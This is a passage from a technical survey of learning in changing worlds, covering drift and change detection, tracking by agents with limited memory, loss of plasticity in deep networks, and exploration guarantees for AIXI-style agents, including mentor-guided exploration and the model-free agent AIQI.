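Their algorithm achieves the second rate, up to logarithmic factors, if $S$ is no more than about $\sqrt T$, which is 1,000 in this example. It needs only the noise level as input, not the change times, the number of regimes or the length of the data. They also prove that no algorithm can reach the second rate in general if changes are much more frequent than this.

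Stored data always include some readings from the wrong regime, because a detector registers every change late and may miss a short segment altogether. Using these readings once does little harm, but they bias the forecasts again each time the agent recalls the regime. The algorithm therefore limits how much any stored block can influence later forecasts. In one experiment, allowing more reuse reduced the error at first but then increased it. The forget-me-not process has no such limit, and its stored models could have the same problem.

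### Drift, frequent changes and false alarms

Suppose a coin's bias drifts steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 over 10,000 tosses. A single KT estimator loses about 1,660 bits compared with somebody who knows the bias at every toss. Partition tree weighting has to approximate the drift with segments of constant bias. With about ten segments it loses about 100 bits, mostly from relearning the bias in each one. Discounting with a memory of 200 tosses loses only about 30 bits, the least of the three, but this depends on the designer guessing the right memory length.

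Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama (2025), in *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses*, show how to handle drift without that guess. They apply fixed share to a continuous range of parameters. After each Bayesian update, the algorithm mixes a little of the original prior back in. For certain losses, including squared error and the logistic loss used in classification, its regret against any drifting sequence of parameters is at most on the order of

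$$d\log T\,\big(1+T^{1/3}P_T^{2/3}\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $P_T$ the total distance they move. The algorithm does not need to know $P_T$. The best earlier bound of this kind grew with $d^{10/3}$, so for ten parameters the new one is about 200 times smaller, ignoring constants. The remaining problem is computing time. For squared error, the work at each step grows in proportion to the length of the data, and for the logistic loss it may grow faster still.

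If changes come too quickly, each segment contains too little data to make learning it worthwhile. For example, if a coin's bias alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 every eight tosses, knowing the bias would save 4.2 bits per segment compared with always forecasting 0.5. Even if every change falls on a midpoint, partition tree weighting may need about 2 bits to mark the segment and 2.5 to learn the bias, so splitting may gain nothing. With 16 tosses per segment, splitting adds at most about 5 bits and saves 8.5.

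The problem gets worse when there is more to relearn. *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* extends the method to an agent that chooses among $A$ actions, and raises the weight on not splitting from $\tfrac12$ to $A/(A+1)$ because the agent must relearn every action in each new segment. With two actions and a change every 10,000 steps on average, the agent's regret was 454, compared with 2,883 for an agent that used only a sliding window of recent data, even though the window matched the average time between changes. With a change every 100 steps, the figures were 4,873 and 8,697. With many actions and frequent changes, a standard algorithm that makes no allowance for change did best.

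Noise can also look like a change. A detector that restarts the predictor after four heads in a row would catch the swap from 0.1 to 0.9 quickly, but a coin that stays at 0.1 would also trigger it about once in 11,000 tosses. For a KT estimator, the unnecessary restart adds less than 8 bits of loss. For a neural network, it could discard days of training. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but longer delays. The choice is harder for small changes because, as Gafni and colleagues note, the number of readings needed to detect a shift grows with the inverse square of its size, so a shift half as large takes four times as many readings.

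Averaging over restarts reduces the problem because the predictor never has to declare a change. On a coin that never changes, partition tree weighting loses at most one bit more than a single KT estimator if the designer sets the maximum length in advance. A chance run of heads still biases its forecasts toward heads for a while, but the old counts remain available and regain weight when tails return.

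All these methods also need data that reveal the change. In one test from the paper on bandits, the action that was initially the best of ten kept its success rate of 0.2, while the rate of another rose from 0.1 to 0.8. An agent that had settled on that initially best action saw no evidence of the change. The version of the algorithm without forced exploration did about as badly as one that assumed a stationary world.

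## Allow for an agent smaller than its world

An unchanging world can look non-stationary to an agent with too little memory, as the fixed coin did to the agent that remembered only ten tosses. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis that in many decision-making problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they expect this to remain true even as computing power grows exponentially.

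A small agent can look for the single approximation that works best on average and keep it, which researchers call converging. Or it can keep adjusting its approximation to suit what it is experiencing now, which they call tracking.

### Tracking in an unchanging world

Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, compared the two in a world with 20 positions, ten black ones in a row and ten white ones. At each step the agent either moves at random to a neighbouring position or looks at the colour of its current one. It has to forecast that colour, and its only memory is one number, $w$. It forecasts black with probability $y=1/(1+e^{-w})$, and after each look it applies the rule

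$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,(s-y),$$

where $s$ is 1 for black and 0 for white, and $\alpha$ is the step size. With $\alpha=4$ and $w$ starting at 0, one look at black raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.92. If the agent then sees white, the forecast falls to 0.23.

Half the positions are black, so the best fixed forecast is 0.5, which loses one bit per look. The table gives the tracking agent's loss, converted to bits, at the best step size Koop tried.

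| Chance of looking at each step | Best step size | Loss per look when tracking | Loss per look with the best fixed $w$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 8 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Tracking helps because the agent usually stays in one colour for a while, so $w$ is a rough record of where it is. To an agent that stores only this number, the world looks like a coin whose bias keeps switching. An agent with more memory could store a probability for each of the 20 positions in the same world and would forecast at least as well.

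Very small step sizes are little better than the fixed forecast, and very large ones are worse because they push $w$ so far in one direction that it takes many looks to bring it back. When the agent rarely looked, Koop improved the forecast further by shrinking $w$ towards zero at every step, so that old sightings lost their influence.

In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver report the same advantage in computer Go. On a 5 × 5 board, a program that learned afresh during each game won most of its games against one that had converged on a single evaluation of positions, even though the converged program had spent longer learning.

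### An agent made of the world's own cells

Koop chose to limit the agent's memory to one number. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that such imposed limits can be arbitrary and hard to measure, and that these limits restrict what researchers can gain by making an agent larger. They instead derive the limit from the fact that the agent is part of its world.

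Their world is an unlimited collection of cells, each of which holds one of a finite set of symbols. It must be universal, meaning that some arrangement of cells can carry out any computation. It must also be local, meaning that every cell follows the same rule and its next symbol depends only on a finite neighbourhood. Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells, meets both conditions. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. You need to know a block of 25 cells to predict one cell two steps ahead, and a block of 441 to predict it ten steps ahead.

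The agent is an automaton (a machine with finitely many states) that occupies some of these cells. Some cells hold its input $x$, others its output $y$, and the rest its internal state $\theta$, which includes everything it has learned. The world's rule makes the cells carry out a policy, $y=\pi(x;\theta)$, and a learning rule, $\theta'=u(x;\theta)$. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the rest of the world can affect the internal state only through the input cells, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states.

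An agent with 100 internal cells of two colours has at most $2^{100}$ internal states. Doubling the number of cells raises this limit to $2^{200}$, but the world has no such limit, so there is always some behaviour that the agent cannot produce. The agent also takes up more than one cell, and one cycle of its computation may take many of the world's steps, so it generally cannot observe the world in full detail.

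AIXI has no such limit. In Koop's world it would learn the layout of the 20 positions and then only need to work out where it was. AIXI reweights its hypotheses forever, but it never has to drop one to make room for another, whereas an embedded agent of any size may have to.

However, an agent's limited capacity matters only if more capacity would help it. A thermostat in an infinite world may need only two internal states to do its job perfectly. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore propose an objective that always rewards extra capacity.

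### Interactivity

They call the objective interactivity. If $b_t=(x_t,y_t)$ is the agent's input and output at step $t$, its interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{I}_T=K(b_{t:t+T-1})-K(b_{t:t+T-1}\mid b_{0:t-1}).$$

Here $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, and in the second term the program can also read the past behaviour. The reference machine is the world itself.

| Next 1,000 bits of behaviour | Program length without the past | Program length with the past | Interactivity |
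| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All zeros | A few bits | A few bits | About 0 |
| New coin flips | About 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits | About 0 |
| An exact repeat of 1,000 earlier coin flips | About 1,000 bits | A few bits | About 1,000 |

Behaviour therefore scores highly if it is complex but predictable from the past. Lewandowski and colleagues use interactivity to measure an agent's capability for continual adaptation, and acknowledge that this thesis is speculative. The last row is a reason to doubt it, since an agent could get that score by replaying a stored recording.

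They prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows with its capacity $C$:

$$\alpha C-O(1)\;<\;\max\mathbb{I}_T\;\le\;C+O(1),$$

where $\alpha$ is now a fraction between 0 and 1. The upper bound holds because a machine cannot generate behaviour much more complex than itself. For the lower bound, they describe an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its history and part to simulate a smaller agent. It goes through all possible futures of length $T$ and picks the output that leads to the most complex future that its history still predicts.

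The upper bound is most convincing for an agent that sees only its own outputs. Inputs also count as behaviour, so a tiny agent watching a repeating loop of a million random bits would have an interactivity of about a million. The bound then holds only if its constant is large enough to cover the loop.

A second theorem states that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. In the proof for automata, any change in the internal state counts as learning. By that standard, a network with frozen parameters that adapts in context is still learning, so the theorem does not show that an agent must keep changing its parameters.

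Because $K$ is not computable in general, the practical version replaces program length with prediction error. A predictor with parameters $\theta$ forecasts the agent's discounted future behaviour, and $\delta$ is its error. The score compares a predictor frozen at its current parameters with one that keeps learning:

$$\hat{\mathbb{I}}_T\approx\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\Big(\delta_{t+k}^2(\theta_{t-1})-\delta_{t+k}^2(\theta_{t+k-1})\Big).$$

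If the frozen predictor's squared errors total 12 and the learning predictor's total 5, the score is 7. If the predictor stops learning, the score is zero by definition. If the policy stops changing, the predictor can catch up with it, and the score falls as well.

Lewandowski and colleagues tested this without an outside world. Each action was a list of 1,000 numbers, and the agent observed only its previous action. A linear predictor forecast the actions, while a network of up to four layers chose them to maximise the score over the next ten steps. The network's layers were either linear or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

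The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure. The linear network sustained its interactivity by producing shifting waves. A linear predictor that kept learning could continue to follow these waves, but a frozen one could follow them only briefly. Widening the linear network raised its interactivity slightly, and adding layers raised it a lot.

The extra layers let the agent change faster, but they did not let it represent anything more complicated, because a stack of linear layers still computes a linear function. A robot that needs nonlinear functions can't simply switch to linear layers. The ReLU network may have failed partly because of the training method, which calculates gradients through ten steps of four layers, the equivalent of a 40-layer network. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that this can make training unstable.

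### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A tracking agent has to remain able to learn. A discounted KT estimator does, because it responds to a new toss as quickly after a million tosses as after a thousand. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed in a wide range of experiments that deep networks often get worse at learning new things. This loss of plasticity is different from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before.

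| Problem | What changes | Result with standard training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling two kinds of ImageNet pictures apart | A new pair of classes for each task | Up to 88% correct on early tasks, but close to or below a linear network by task 2,000 |
| Classifying CIFAR-100 images | Five more classes at a time, up to 100 | Better than a network trained from scratch up to 40 classes, 5% less accurate at 100 |
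| Simulated walking ant | Floor friction, every 2 million steps | Performs well until the first change, then worse and worse |
| The same ant with constant friction | Only the ant's own behaviour | Improves for about 3 million steps, then collapses and fails every episode after 20 million |

The ant with constant friction loses a good way of walking and cannot relearn it, even though its world does not change. Researchers typically stop such experiments after 3 million steps, about when the decline begins.

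As the networks lost plasticity, their weights grew, more of their units stopped responding to any input, and the remaining units became more redundant. On a series of 800 tasks with scrambled images of digits, up to 25 per cent of the units stopped responding. With Adam, one of the most widely used training algorithms, about 60 per cent did.

Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called continual backpropagation, which adds one operation to ordinary training. It keeps a running score for each unit, equal to the size of the unit's output times the total size of its outgoing weights, and periodically replaces the unit with the lowest score. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so the network's output barely changes. The algorithm then protects the new unit from replacement for a set number of updates. In the CIFAR-100 test, it replaced about one unit every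 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.

This eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. The ant on the constant floor also kept improving for all 50 million steps, but only when the method included a small penalty on large weights. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, the network reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the data, while a new network needed about 125. But the scores reflect only current data, so a unit that matters only in snow would score poorly all summer, and the algorithm might replace it.

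*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links the loss of plasticity to growing weights, which make each training step smaller relative to the weights, and finds that raising the learning rate again can restore much of the lost plasticity. *FIRE* (2026) proposes a way to reinitialise weights that balances plasticity against forgetting.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that most earlier tests switched tasks abruptly. When they blended each task into the next, networks lost much less plasticity. They also prove, under assumptions about the shape of the loss function, that training can follow a good solution as it moves if each change is small enough.

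But gradual change does not always prevent the loss. In one of Dohare and colleagues' tests, a network with five hidden units had to imitate a fixed network with 100 while the inputs changed slowly, one bit at a time. The small network could never fully match the large one, so it had to keep adapting as the inputs changed. Its error fell at first but then rose with all six types of unit they tried, and with some it rose to the level of a linear model.

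### Whether a larger model solves the problem

Some researchers expect scale to remove most of these difficulties. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. If so, an agent trained on enough simulated worlds might cope with the real one without further learning.

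Results from robotics offer some support. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements, on one task after another. The models forgot little and kept learning well. The method combined a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning on the robot's own current behaviour, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Removing any one of the three made the models forget earlier tasks badly. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) likewise suggests that conclusions from small networks trained from scratch may not apply to large pretrained ones.

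These results are compatible with a slow loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues expected little loss when a pretrained network learns only a few more tasks, because the loss builds up over many tasks. Resistance to forgetting is also a separate property from plasticity.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested the effect of model size. They trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens per turn. At intervals they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

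Every model eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly, although the larger ones improved for longer first. This slowdown was much milder than in the ant experiments. It also appeared in the three smallest model sizes trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt switches were not the only cause. No single internal measure explained it. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95 per cent of the units in one layer became almost inactive, but a smaller model deteriorated more without a continuing rise in inactive units.

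The decline began after roughly

$$1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.827}$$

turns for a model with $P$ parameters. A model ten times as large therefore lasts 6.7 times as long. The table applies the formula to three sizes, the last two well beyond the range tested.

| Parameters | Turns before decline | Tokens | Training updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 54 | 270 billion | 0.5 million |
| 1 billion | 360 | 1.8 trillion | 3.4 million |
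| 7 billion | 1,800 | 9 trillion | 17 million |

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that the extrapolation agrees with earlier work by Springer and colleagues. In that work, one-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while seven-billion-parameter models showed no consistent sign of this at 2 trillion.

Scale delays the problem, but how soon a robot would face it depends on whether the damage comes from the amount of data or the number of updates. Every update in these experiments used about half a million tokens, so the results don't show which is responsible. A robot with a one-billion-parameter model that takes in 1,000 tokens a second would need 57 years to reach 1.8 trillion tokens. If it updates its weights once a second, it would reach 3.4 million updates in 40 days. Its designer could detect the decline with the same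 kind of test, regularly training a copy of the network on a reserved task to see whether it learns as fast as before.

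## Choose actions that bring in the data the agent needs

A network that can still learn also needs useful data, and an agent gets its data only by acting. The error bound covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, so the agent can stay wrong forever about an action it avoids, and it may avoid that action because of the wrong belief.

### Two doors

Suppose a robot chooses between two doors at every step. The left door always gives a reward of 0.6. The right door gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to the first possibility. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. On a scale where a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1, always choosing the left door has a value of 0.6.

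One look behind the right door would show the robot whether that door gives a reward. If it does, the robot can stay there for a value of 1. If it does not, the robot has lost one step and goes back to the left door, for a value of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The expected value of looking is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.586, which is less than the 0.6 from the left door, so the robot stays with the left door. The left door gives 0.6 under both hypotheses, so choosing it provides no evidence about the right door. The probability that the right door gives a reward stays at 0.1, and the robot makes the same choice at every later step.

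If the right door actually gives a reward of 1, the robot predicts every percept it receives perfectly and still gets 0.4 less reward per step than it could, forever. It would have checked the right door if it had given this possibility a probability above 0.13. With a discount of 0.99 this threshold falls to 0.015, so a more patient agent explores more, but with any discount below 1 there are some beliefs the agent never tests.

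AIXI has the same weakness. As Leike and Hutter explain, its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, which is called on-policy convergence. Its estimates for actions it does not take need not converge.

### Priors that stop exploration

Leike and Hutter's reference machine that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy, described earlier, is an extreme case. They call its prior dogmatic, and their proof shows why experience cannot correct it. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture and $\pi$ the policy. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and pays zero forever after the first departure. The dogmatic mixture is

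$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

$\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions as long as the agent follows $\pi$, so no evidence changes their relative weights. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\nu$ keeps 99 per cent of the weight. Departing from $\pi$ is then worth just under 0.01 at most, so AIXI keeps following $\pi$ whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, for example, a policy that gets every third bit right averages 1/3 per step. A dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to that policy, although random guessing would average 1/2. An agent that considers only the next reward avoids this problem because later punishments don't affect its choices. Simpler model classes do not remove the problem. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to them by pairing each environment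 with a modified copy that punishes departures from the policy, and giving the copy much more weight.

AIXI can also stop exploring under an ordinary prior. Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI can be suboptimal, and extended the result to any fixed prior. This refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally on average in every computable environment.

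*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of an agent that stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the change never coming, and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to its coming at step $i$. With a discount of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore early on.

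Suppose the agent tries the second action again at step 100 and gets no reward. It is then 99 per cent sure that the change will never come. Another attempt at any later time is worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent never tries again and will not find out if the second action starts to give reward at step 5,000. By the same formula, any failed attempt after step 8 ends exploration for good.

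### What "optimal" can mean for a learner

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality cannot distinguish a good agent from a bad one. This is because, for any policy, there is a computable environment that rewards what the policy does at some point and punishes the alternative.

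Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed two standards that concern behaviour in the long run. Write $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ for the value of the agent's policy in the true environment $\mu$ after the history so far, and $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ for the highest value any policy could achieve from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0$$

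in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero, which allows serious mistakes forever at a vanishing share of steps.

They proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong standard in all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount. In their proof, going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of down moves, because each run would noticeably lower its value. A second world is identical up to that point, but afterward such a run would unlock a reward of 1 for every later down move. With a discount of 0.9, a run of three would be long enough. The agent sees the same percepts in both worlds, so it never unlocks the reward.

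No computable deterministic policy can meet the weak standard. For any such policy, there is a computable world that gives a reward of 1 exactly when the agent departs from the policy, so an agent that follows it gets no reward there. Lattimore and Hutter thought it possible but unlikely that a computable policy with access to random numbers could escape this argument.

### Adding exploration

Lattimore and Hutter designed an agent to meet the weak standard. It acts as if it were in the first environment on a list that fits its whole history. At step $t$, it also starts a burst of random actions with probability $1/t$, and the burst lasts about $\log t$ steps. The bursts have to lengthen because some discoveries require a long unbroken sequence of actions. With a constant discount factor, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

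The guarantee sets no limit on how long learning takes. The agent starts only about 14 bursts in its first million steps. If a discovery requires one particular sequence of ten yes-or-no actions from the start of a burst, one burst in 1,024 succeeds on average. The agent would need more than $10^{400}$ steps to start 1,024 bursts.

In Thompson sampling, the agent uses its beliefs to choose its experiments. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment over one effective horizon, and then draws again. An effective horizon is long enough to contain nearly all of the discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, 44 steps contain 99 per cent.

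With Thompson sampling, the robot with two doors would draw a world where the right door gives a reward one time in ten. If that door were empty, the robot would still stay for the remaining 43 steps and lose about 26 units of reward in total. Staying is wasteful here, but the robot needs to persist in worlds where the reward comes only at the end of a long sequence. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap to the best policy goes to zero, at an unknown rate, provided the true environment is in the agent's class. Meulemans and colleagues also name Thompson sampling as a remedy for bad priors.

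An optimistic agent acts as if the most rewarding hypothesis consistent with its data were true. The robot would try the right door at once, however unlikely it considered a reward there. Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that this strategy is asymptotically optimal for any finite or compact class of environments. If the class contained all computable environments, the agent could always find one in which an action it has not yet tried leads to very high reward.

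Orseau introduced knowledge-seeking agents, which choose actions for the information they expect to gain. They measure this information as the expected relative entropy between their weights after the experiment and their weights before. The robot expects to gain 0.47 bits from a first look behind the right door and nothing from a second. Such an agent does not seek out outcomes merely because they are unpredictable. If it already knows that a door gives a reward at random half the time, it learns nothing from the next outcome about which world it is in.

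BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore and Hutter designed and Leike later revised, explores when the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, and otherwise maximises reward. Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, explores with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) proved that Inq meets the strong standard in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon stays bounded. The earlier impossibility proof does not rule this out because Inq explores at random. Its probability of exploring shrinks to zero, and so does the reward lost to exploring, but Inq never stops exploring entirely, so it can still detect later changes in the environment.

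| Method | What triggers exploration | Guarantee | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random bursts | Chance, ever more rarely | Optimal on average over time | Deterministic computable world, constant discount factor |
| Thompson sampling | Drawing a different world | Expected gap goes to zero | Countable class that contains the true world |
| Optimism | A better world that the data still allow | Asymptotically optimal | Finite or compact class |
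| BayesExp | Expected information above a falling threshold | Optimal on average over time | Computable world, prior with finite entropy |
| Inq | Expected information, through a probability | Gap goes to zero | As for BayesExp, with a bounded horizon |

### When exploring does irreversible harm

All these guarantees compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation. A robot that has fallen down a staircase and broken its motor counts as optimal if nothing it could do would help. Regret is measured from the start of the agent's life, so it would count the fall as a loss at every later step. Leike and colleagues can therefore bound the growth of regret for Thompson sampling only under a recoverability assumption, roughly that the agent can always make up for its mistakes.

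Cohen and colleagues showed in 2020 that the weaker kind of guarantee leads to disaster in a dangerous world. They assume only that no course of action in the true world brings near-maximal reward forever. They prove that, for any computable policy, any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, and any number of steps, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will infinitely often follow that policy from that situation for that many steps.

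Suppose the agent tried something exactly five times and then never again. There is another computable world where everything so far is the same, but a sixth attempt brings maximal reward from then on. An agent that is optimal in every computable world must be optimal in this one too, so it tries a sixth time. The same argument applies after every later attempt.

If an action has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, an agent that keeps trying it is certain to be destroyed eventually. With a 1 per cent risk per attempt, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of surviving 69 attempts and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. The only alternative under the theorem is that the opportunity for destruction disappears. For example, the robot might end up somewhere without stairs. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent that can do much in the real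 world can usually also destroy itself. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly optimal agents.

The theorem applies to an agent that lives forever and doesn't specify when the accident will happen, but it still undermines asymptotic optimality as a goal for a robot. Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out. Because exploring can do permanent harm, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring is partly a virtue, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable. Whether it stops at a sensible point depends on the prior.

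### Letting a mentor explore

Some approaches to safe exploration restrict the agent to actions from which it can probably return, or have it explore in a simulator. Cohen and colleagues instead leave exploration to a mentor, such as a human operator. Their agent, Mentee, normally maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. With probability $\beta$, it lets the mentor choose the action:

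$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,G_{m,k}\Big\}.$$

Here $G_{m,k}$ is the information about the world and the mentor's policy that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee defers. Including recent values of $G$ keeps the probability of deferring up during a stretch of $m$ steps, so the mentor has a chance to complete it.

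Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to its mentor goes to zero, and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The proofs require Mentee's prior to include both the true world and the mentor's true policy. Mentee can surpass a mediocre mentor, but it is not guaranteed to reach the best possible performance. It is also not guaranteed to be safe, because it can still destroy itself by generalising wrongly while pursuing reward.

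Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 units of reward at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself, while deferring to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The other three agents explored until they fell into traps. The comparison mainly shows the value of the mentor's knowledge, since those three had no access to it.

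If a mentor can recognise danger, Cohen and colleagues think it is better to have the mentor veto individual actions instead. Their method suits mentors who avoid danger by habit but cannot recognise every dangerous plan. For a household robot, much would depend on whether the operator's habits are safe for a machine with a different body.

### AIQI: predicting returns

All the agents described so far learn a model of the world and use it to choose actions. Model-free methods, common in practical reinforcement learning, directly learn how much reward each action leads to. Kim and Lee proved in 2026 that a model-free agent can also be asymptotically near-optimal in general environments. They call their agent AIQI, for Universal AI with Q-Induction, where $Q$ is the usual symbol for the value of an action.

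AIQI predicts its own return, the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$R_{t,H}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

It rounds this number down to one of $M$ levels, so that a sequence predictor can treat it as a symbol $z_t$. For example, with a discount of 0.5, a horizon of three steps and rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the return is 0.625, which rounds down to 0.6 with ten levels.

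A Bayesian mixture $\psi$ gives a probability to each level after the history $h_{<t}$ and a possible action $a$. The estimated value of the action is

$$\hat Q(h_{<t},a)=\sum_{z} z\;\psi(z\mid h_{<t}\,a).$$

AIQI picks a random action with a fixed probability $\tau$, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. It does not search through possible futures.

AIQI trains its predictors on histories with returns inserted only at every $N$th step, where $N$ is at least $H$. It does not insert a return after every action because the return of the latest action depends on rewards that have not yet arrived. It keeps $N$ separate predictors, one for each starting point.

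Suppose $H$ and $N$ are both 3. To choose its action at step 10, AIQI uses a predictor whose history includes the returns of steps 1, 4 and 7. The return of step 7 depends on the rewards at steps 7, 8 and 9, which AIQI has already received. At step 11 it uses a second predictor, whose history includes the returns of steps 2, 5 and 8. All three predictors' histories include every action and percept, but each predictor learns from only a third of the returns. With long horizons this could slow learning considerably.

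### What the AIQI theorem guarantees

Kim and Lee prove that, given suitable settings and a suitable class of predictors, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable from its current situation. The exploration rate must be at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$, where $\gamma$ is the discount. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, their conditions allow one random action in 1,000 steps, 1,000 levels of return, a horizon of 66 steps and a period of 104.

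The fixed exploration rate solves the problem of the two doors. Because AIQI takes every action with at least a small probability at every step, it eventually gets evidence against a wrong forecast about an action it has avoided. The proof extends this to sequences of actions, which is why the period must exceed the horizon. Once the value estimates are nearly right, AIQI can gain very little by changing any single action. Kim and Lee add up these small gains over the extra steps and show that discounting makes everything after those steps negligible.

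But rare sequences provide evidence slowly. With two actions and the settings above, the proof covers sequences of up to 39 steps and multiplies the prediction error by as much as $2000^{39}$, or about $10^{129}$. The error eventually shrinks enough to offset any fixed factor, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of when. AIQI also never stops taking random actions, so it will eventually try any dangerous action that remains available.

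The main condition is a grain of truth, which is harder for AIQI to meet than for AIXI. AIXI's prior has to include the true environment, while AIQI's predictors must include the true distribution of its own returns. That distribution depends on AIQI's later actions, which depend on the predictors themselves, so giving weight to every computable environment does not ensure that the predictors include it. Kim and Lee meet the condition with reflective oracles, a theoretical device for agents that reason about themselves.

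AIQI can also fail when it learns from a history that another policy generated. A policy is self-optimising if it becomes optimal after such a history. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is self-optimising whenever any policy is, but Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is not.

In a version of their counterexample, a machine gives a reward of 1 if the operator presses button 1 five times in a row, and nothing if the operator starts with button 1 and then presses another. Starting with any other button guarantees 0.3. Suppose the recorded operator completes the sequence in only 15 per cent of the rounds that start with button 1. The average recorded reward is then 0.15 for starting with button 1 and 0.3 for starting with any other. AIQI learns these averages and avoids button 1, although it could easily press it five times. An agent that had learned how the machine works would collect the full reward.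 A robot that uses a return predictor will probably have the same problem if it is trained on the logs of clumsier robots, at least until it has enough experience of its own.

### AIQI-CTW against a planner

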